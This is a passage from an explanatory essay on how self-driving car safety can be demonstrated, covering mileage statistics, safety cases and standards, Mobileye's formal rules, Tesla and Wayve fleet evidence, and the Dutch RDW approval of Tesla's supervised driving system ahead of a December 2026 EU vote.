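PilotNet's long trip had one takeover, which is consistent with the claimed average of 500 km between takeovers, but also with an average of 274 km.

Deaths are much rarer. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2024, and its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06. A car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made the same calculation with the death rate at the time and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5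 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. A test that allows for some deaths needs more miles. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, the test would need more than five billion miles to have an even chance of proving that the car is safer.

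The baseline figure of 1.2 includes drunk drivers, old cars and country roads. Motorways are safer per mile than other roads, so a system that only drives on motorways should be compared with the motorway rate. If that rate is half the average, the required distance doubles from 250 million miles to 500 million.

Takeovers are easier to count than deaths because they are far more frequent, but converting takeovers into deaths requires knowing what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. PilotNet averaged about 500 km (310 miles) between takeovers. If just one in a thousand of those takeovers prevented a death, an invented figure, then without a safety driver there would be a death every 310,000 miles, about 270 times the human rate.

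### Updates, easy routes and supervisors

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 30,000 km without a failure, and the company installs a new network every 5,000 km. If the network had never changed, the test would rule out a failure rate above one per 10,000 km. But the newest network has driven only 5,000 km, which rules out only a rate above about one per 1,700 km.

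The choice of roads can exaggerate a system's reliability even more. Suppose a network fails once every 500 km on ordinary motorway and once in every 50 splits or merges, and these occur every 5 km. It will fail about three times in 500 km, or once every 167 km on average. A test that leaves out splits and merges would give a figure of 500 km.

A good record in narrow conditions can also hide how fragile a system is, as it did with PilotNet. For a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned PilotNet with recordings made on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it no longer stayed in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. Bojarski and colleagues fixed both problems by retraining PilotNet on the spot, and it then drove well for the whole event.

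Supervision is harder to correct for, because a good supervisor prevents the crashes that the test is supposed to count. If a network creates a hazard every 500 km and its supervisor catches 999 out of 1,000, the pair crashes once every 500,000 km. That rate is a poor measure of the network's own safety, because the network would crash a thousand times as often without the supervisor.

As with an automatic monitor, a better network can make the pair less safe, in this case because a supervisor with less to do gets bored. If the network creates only one hazard every 5,000 km but the supervisor catches just 95% of hazards, the pair crashes once every 100,000 km, five times as often as before.

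Driver boredom is a practical problem. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The films can't be used to calculate how often drivers fall asleep, because nobody knows how many drivers stayed awake unfilmed.

A partial remedy is to simulate what would have happened without each takeover. Waymo published such an analysis in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. Of the 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulation. The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

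### Adding prior evidence

Engineers judge a car by more than its road miles. They also consider how it did in simulation and on test tracks, how earlier versions drove, and what its fallback can do. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with road results.

Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a new car's death rate is half the human rate and a 10% chance that it is three times the human rate. It then drives 50 million miles without a death. That has a 74% chance of happening if the car is safe and a 17% chance if it is dangerous. The probability that the car is dangerous falls to

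0.10 × 0.17 / (0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.74) = 2.5%

This is much more useful than the 3/n rule's result for 50 million miles, which is only that the death rate is probably less than five times the human rate.

However, a sceptic who starts at 50% would end at about 19% with the same 50 million miles. The sceptic and the company disagree almost entirely about the earlier evidence, so the company has to defend that evidence. If the 90% came mainly from a simulator with a fault like PilotNet's in 2019, the real figure could be much lower, and the simulator results and road miles would seem to support each other until the car reached a situation that the simulator had misrepresented.

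Updates raise the same issue. Most of the miles driven with the previous version still count if the new version is at least as good, but that assumption needs its own evidence. PilotNet's driving on the road got worse in 2019 even though it had more training data and a higher simulator score.

### The safety case, premise by premise

No single test can show whether a self-driving system is safe enough, so companies and regulators increasingly use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Three published standards describe what it should contain.

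ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, the software may mistake a strip of sunlight for a lane line even though the camera is working. Under the standard, developers test known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults.

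ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for machine learning, including how developers specify, collect and check their data. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for indicators that show when an assumption has stopped being true.

None of these three sets a failure rate that every car must meet. The developer has to choose one and defend it.

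The table sets out the argument for a steering network that would drive on motorways.

| Premise | Evidence needed | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are defined | Road types, speeds and weather, and proof that the car notices when it leaves them | ISO 21448, UL 4600 |
| The data are adequate | Coverage of those conditions, correct labels, examples of recovery | ISO/PAS 8800 |
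| Commands are bounded | Tests of the code that limits steering | ISO 26262 |
| The monitor and fallback work | Missed hazards and warning time, measured with the current network | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| The simulation is valid | Paired real and simulated drives | ISO 21448, UL 4600 |
| Road results support the claimed rate | Distance and failures for each version, with the role of supervisors | ISO 21448 |
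| Surveillance continues after release | Incident reports and thresholds for action | ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 |

Every later premise in the argument for release depends on how the operating conditions are defined. PilotNet's results exclude splits and merges, so a safety case based on them could cover only the stretches of road in between. Every motorway trip ends at an exit, so the car would have to recognise the exit in time to hand over control.

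Training data must be correctly labelled as well as plentiful. Bojarski and colleagues found that a few wrongly labelled recordings could cause unexpected failures. They ran a trained network over newly labelled recordings, flagged the places where it disagreed strongly with the labels, and had their most experienced labellers recheck them. This catches careless mistakes, though it would not catch a mistake that the network had already learned to copy.

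Limits on steering are the easiest premise to establish, but they give the driver only about a second to react. The argument therefore depends much more on the monitor and fallback. A company that cites last year's monitor test as evidence for this year's network has a gap in its safety case.

Monitoring after release is useful only if someone has set a threshold for action in advance, because otherwise each incident can be explained away on its own. For example, the company might have to restrict the system once unexplained lane departures reach one per 100,000 km.

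The argument for release also requires all seven premises to be true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 70%. The car might still be safe if one were false, since a good fallback can make up for poor training data, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product released. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed with 14 people on board, and the official inquiry found that its safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment, partly to guard against this.

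### Mobileye's rules around the network

Developers disagree about which premise the argument for release should rely on most. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, relies most on formal rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out the company's argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets a target death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and calculates that proving it on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving. A company would have to drive those miles again after every update. The paper therefore proposes rules that define a safe distance from other road users, and proves that a car that follows them will never cause a crash. A learned planner may propose any manoeuvre, but the rules limit what the car actually does.

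For steering, the rule sets a minimum gap between two cars driving side by side. Suppose each might drift toward the other with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second before it responds, and then corrects at 1 m/s². Each car moves 12.5 cm before responding and another 12.5 cm while correcting, so the cars need a gap of at least 50 cm, plus a small allowance for normal wandering within the lane. If the gap gets smaller than that, both have to steer apart.

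Like other limits outside the network, the rules stay the same when the network changes. They are also public, so if two cars collide, investigators can work out which one broke the rules. But the proof has the usual weakness of assuming correct perception, and it assumes that other drivers stay within set limits.

Mobileye guards against perception errors by building two separate systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. If each misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will miss it together about once in 100 million hours. A company could hardly test the combined system for 100 million hours, but it can test each system for 10,000. Independence is difficult to ensure, however, because conditions such as heavy snow affect cameras and lidar alike. If even 1% of one system's errors coincide with the other's, the two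 systems will fail together once in a million hours.

### Fleet evidence from Tesla and Wayve

Others argue that the hard part of driving is too varied for hand-written rules. Bojarski and colleagues give the example of a bridge near their office. They argue that such rules could steer a car along its clearly marked section but would probably fail 50 m further on, where repeated repairs had left a confusing patchwork. Wayve, a British company, makes a similar case in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which proposes building the whole driving system around learning from data.

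The best argument for a large fleet is that it encounters rare situations. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once every 10 million km. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 km a year, would together have a 39% chance of meeting it within a year. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, counted nearly 40,000 Teslas with the company's supervised driving system that had covered about 24 million km in little more than two months. Over that distance, a fleet would meet the situation two or three times, and engineers could then train the system on the recordings.

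A company can also use its fleet to answer questions that a test team cannot. If it installed two software versions on randomly chosen cars, differences in roads and drivers would largely cancel out, and any remaining difference in performance would be good evidence of which version works better under supervision.

Published fleet figures are much weaker than this. In November 2025, Tesla reported an average of about 5 million miles between major collisions with its system on, compared with about 0.7 million for the average US driver. But Teslas are newer than the average car, their drivers choose where to switch the system on, and a human was supervising throughout. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety statistics highly exaggerated.

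Wayve's published road evidence is careful but small. An early paper, *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), describes a network trained on about 30 hours of human driving that steered a car and set its speed over 35 km of unfamiliar city routes. Even with no takeovers, 35 km would be enough to rule out only average rates above one takeover every 12 km. The paper shows that imitation can transfer to new streets, but it was not meant as an argument for release.

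### Aidoptation and driving without learned decisions

The simplest way to avoid all these difficulties is not to let a learned model drive. Aidoptation, a Belgian company that grew out of driverless racing, takes this position. In July 2026 the company announced that it had permission to test a fully self-driving car at 120 km/h on 100 km of Belgian motorway (Popa, 2026, *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*). The car carries lidar, radar and cameras, and the company says that deterministic models, not AI, make its driving decisions.

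There is a good case for using conventional control and hand-written rules on motorways. The lanes are wide and well marked, there are no pedestrians or traffic lights, and conventional control theory handles lane keeping well. Engineers can trace a bad decision to a particular rule and correct it without changing the car's behaviour everywhere else. A crash at motorway speed is also more likely to kill. At 120 km/h, a car covers 50 m in 1.5 seconds, about the time an average driver takes to react.

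Calling the advantage of conventional rules "deterministic" is slightly misleading, because a trained network with fixed weights also gives the same output for the same input. The advantage is that engineers can read the rules and predict their effect on inputs nobody has tried. The car must still recognise lanes and vehicles from sensor data, and an error there will lead even a readable rule to the wrong decision. A permit to test lets developers start collecting evidence, but it does not show how safely the car drives.

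### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW became the first authority in the EU to approve Tesla's supervised driving system, then called FSD Supervised. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remains responsible. RDW stresses that the car "is not self-driving". Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and check whether their hands are free to take over. The system temporarily locks out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive.

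The system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the rules for assisted steering and speed. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says it departs from existing rules mainly because it doesn't require the driver's continuous physical participation. Its speed control can also adapt to surrounding traffic. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation, which allows new technology that breaks existing rules if it is at least as safe. This kind of approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it.

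Tesla said its evidence included over 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers, over 4,500 track scenarios and documents on more than 400 requirements (Electrek, 2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, lists the regulator's own work as more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. RDW also compared data from test cars that used the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it.

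Comparing similar cars on the same continent is much better than comparing Teslas with the average car. But RDW's explanation doesn't identify who drove the test cars, and trained testers may be more careful than customers. The 1.8 million km of driving RDW mentions is also not much for comparing crashes. If the other Teslas had one injury crash per million km (an invented figure), a system that was no safer would have a 17% chance of driving 1.8 million km without one. The distance could be enough for comparing frequent events such as hard braking or lane departures, but RDW doesn't say which events it compared.

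RDW also changed the wording of its conclusion. In April, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because the system monitors the driver strictly. In June, it called the system "at least as safe", which is easier to support.

After approval, RDW required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. The 24 million km driven by June passed "without any relevant incidents". Taken at face value, this rules out a rate above one incident every 8 million km. However, RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say whether the system was on for the whole distance. Even at the US death rate, we would expect only 0.18 deaths in 24 million km, so we could learn almost nothing from an absence of deaths. In late November, RDW said it had still not had to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes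 com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

### The dispute over undisclosed data

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because RDW treats the details as Tesla's commercial secrets. Kirkham and Mannes obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the safety review confidential. Experts on European vehicle law told them that RDW was withholding far too much.

Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on them, and NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports RDW's statement that Tesla had not supplied misleading data. Reuters' report and RDW's response could both be true if RDW gave the American figures no weight, but nobody outside can confirm that without seeing the file.

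The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, challenged the approval within a week. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it objected that the system seemed to go beyond even the planned extension of Regulation 171. It also questioned RDW's statement that using the system correctly makes a positive contribution to road safety. Because that statement covers only correct use, it leaves out inattentive drivers, who are the main worry with a hands-off system.

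Popa notes that in its US reports on the two fatal crashes of October 2025, Tesla also blacked out the field for the system's operating area. Without that field, outsiders cannot tell whether the system was being used where it was designed to work.

Tesla could answer most of the statistical questions by publishing a failure rate, the distance driven to measure it and the definition of a failure. It has a legitimate interest in hiding its designs from competitors, but they would learn very little about how a network works from this information.

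RDW also says that the American and European software versions are not comparable. This is a fair reason not to count either American crashes directly against the European system or American miles in its favour.

### The European decision

By 4 December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology. Its member states are due to vote on 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, and that all national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

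Tesla changed the system during the autumn to win support, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Attention warnings come earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed a quick approval in October, when Tesla offered to change the name. France, which had at first opposed the system, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Jakobi also cites a letter from the European Commission saying that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

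In November RDW approved the new name and other changes and saw no need to amend the original approval, because it found that they would not harm the way the system drives, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). That conclusion is reasonable for a lower speed setting, but it would need new evidence for a retrained steering network, because retraining can make the network drive worse in situations where nobody intended to change its behaviour.

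ETSC also objects to the procedure. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticises the prospect of a committee allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, behind closed doors and based on one national approval. National authorities can run their own tests, as France said in September it would, but they will all depend heavily on the Dutch file.

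### UN rules and testing after release

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 covers cars without a supervising driver. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises its standard as being at least as safe as a human, and describes the demands on driving skill as modest. Road testing alone would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car meets this standard for deaths. The UN approach therefore combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, physical and virtual tests, and reporting after release.

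The EU has had rules for self-driving vehicles since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses how these rules deal with systems that nobody can fully inspect. They restrict where the vehicle may drive, and they require tests of how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios rather than an examination of how each part works. They also rely on road tests and monitoring after sale, which in Eriksson's view removes the boundary between testing and deployment. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

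The rarity of fatal crashes supports much of this argument. No affordable test programme can measure a death rate before release, so some of the evidence has to come from ordinary traffic. Tesla's system is driver assistance and falls under different rules, but it followed the same pattern, since the 50% speed setting was in use on Dutch roads for about seven months before RDW approved the lower limit.

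Experiments normally have a published outcome measure and a rule for stopping early, and road users who never agreed to take part have a strong claim to both. In its public explanation, RDW does not define a relevant incident or state how many would end the approval.
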